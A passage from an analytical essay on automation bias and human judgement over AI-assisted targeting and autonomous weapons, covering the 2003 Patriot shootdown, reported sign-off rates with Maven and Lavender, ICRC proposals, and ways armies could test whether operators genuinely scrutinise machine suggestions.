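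Automation bias has also killed people. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing both of its crew, after the system classified it as an anti-radar missile. The battery's crew had the authority to refuse to fire, but Britain's Ministry of Defence found that they had about a minute to decide and that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

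### Forty-five seconds for each target

Some targeting officers have spent less than a minute on a target. In 2024 Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that an American officer working with Maven could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. He described his part as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Signing off on a target isn't the same as ordering a strike, and other people may check the target later, but each of them may assume that somebody else has looked carefully.

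Suppose 10% of the machine's suggestions are wrong. If the officer reviews 30 an hour, he sees 3 mistakes, and if he catches half of them, 1.5 get through. At 80 an hour, he sees 8 mistakes. To let through no more than before, he would have to catch 6.5 of them, or 81%, with less than half the time to check each suggestion. If he still catches only half, the share of approved targets that are wrong stays the same, but the number of people mistakenly put in danger rises from 1.5 to 4 an hour.

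What a person checks also matters more than how long the check takes. Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person a program called Lavender had marked as a militant in Gaza. His sources said they mainly confirmed that the target was a man, although they knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied relying on the program in this way and said analysts had to verify each target independently. If the sources are right, a longer check of the same kind would still not have caught a male civilian wrongly marked as a militant.

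Schwarz and Renic argue in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that machines deserve scrutiny for changing the role of human decision-makers. An officer who searched for targets himself would have noticed a good deal about a street along the way, but one who approves a list sees only what the software shows him. He may have the same implicit understanding, but he has much less information to apply it to.

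### Judgement at activation and at each strike

The operator in *Castle* used his judgement at the moment of the strike, when he could see the wedding car. A commander whose only decision is to activate an autonomous weapon has to think of weddings in advance, so he faces part of the same problem as a programmer. The commander's task is easier, because he only needs to anticipate what might happen in one place over a limited time, and he may have days to ask people who know the area.

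The commander's judgement gets less reliable the longer the weapon operates. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. Suppose there is a 5% chance each hour that something will make the commander's assessment wrong. The chance that it still holds after *t* hours is 0.95^*t*, which is 99.8% for a two-minute flight but only 74% for a six-hour search. In a busy town the hourly risk could be much higher.

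For implicit understanding to matter, each kind of judgement needs different conditions:

| | At activation | At each strike |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Long enough to study the place, followed by a mission short enough for the assessment to stay true | Long enough to look at the scene and form an opinion, which may take minutes if civilians could be present |
| Information | Who uses the place and when, and what the weapon tends to mistake for a target | Live video and the machine's reasons, as well as its label for the target |
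| Freedom to refuse | Authority to cancel the mission or limit where the weapon goes and what it attacks | A working link to the weapon, and no penalty for rejecting a target |

It also matters what happens if the operator does nothing. If the weapon needs approval before it attacks, hesitation protects the people on the screen. If it can attack without approval, an uneasy operator who needs another minute has in effect agreed to the attack.

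Freedom to refuse also depends on how an army treats those who refuse. If an officer rejects a target who later kills soldiers, his superiors may ask why he ignored the machine. If he mistakenly approves an attack on a civilian, he can say that the machine recommended it and that he followed procedure. He therefore has a good reason to approve doubtful targets, whatever he feels about them.

Armies could test whether their operators are exercising judgement. Airport security companies insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners check, to see whether the screeners notice. An army could plant wrong suggestions among a machine's recommendations and block any attack that an operator approved on the basis of one. Operators who approved most of the planted mistakes would not be providing the check that the rule was meant to secure.

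In a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement throughout the targeting process, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. This is sensible because a careful decision about where to send a weapon may save more civilians than a rushed veto at the end. But good planning can't replace watching the street when an unforeseen danger arises.

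The ICRC's proposals would reduce that danger by restricting what autonomous weapons can attack. They would ban those that target people and limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. A commander can judge such targets more confidently in advance, because a tank is much less likely than a bus to be in civilian use an hour later. A petrol station isn't military by nature, so this rule would have forbidden the attack in Zaporizhzhia before launch, without relying on anybody to notice the people at the pumps.
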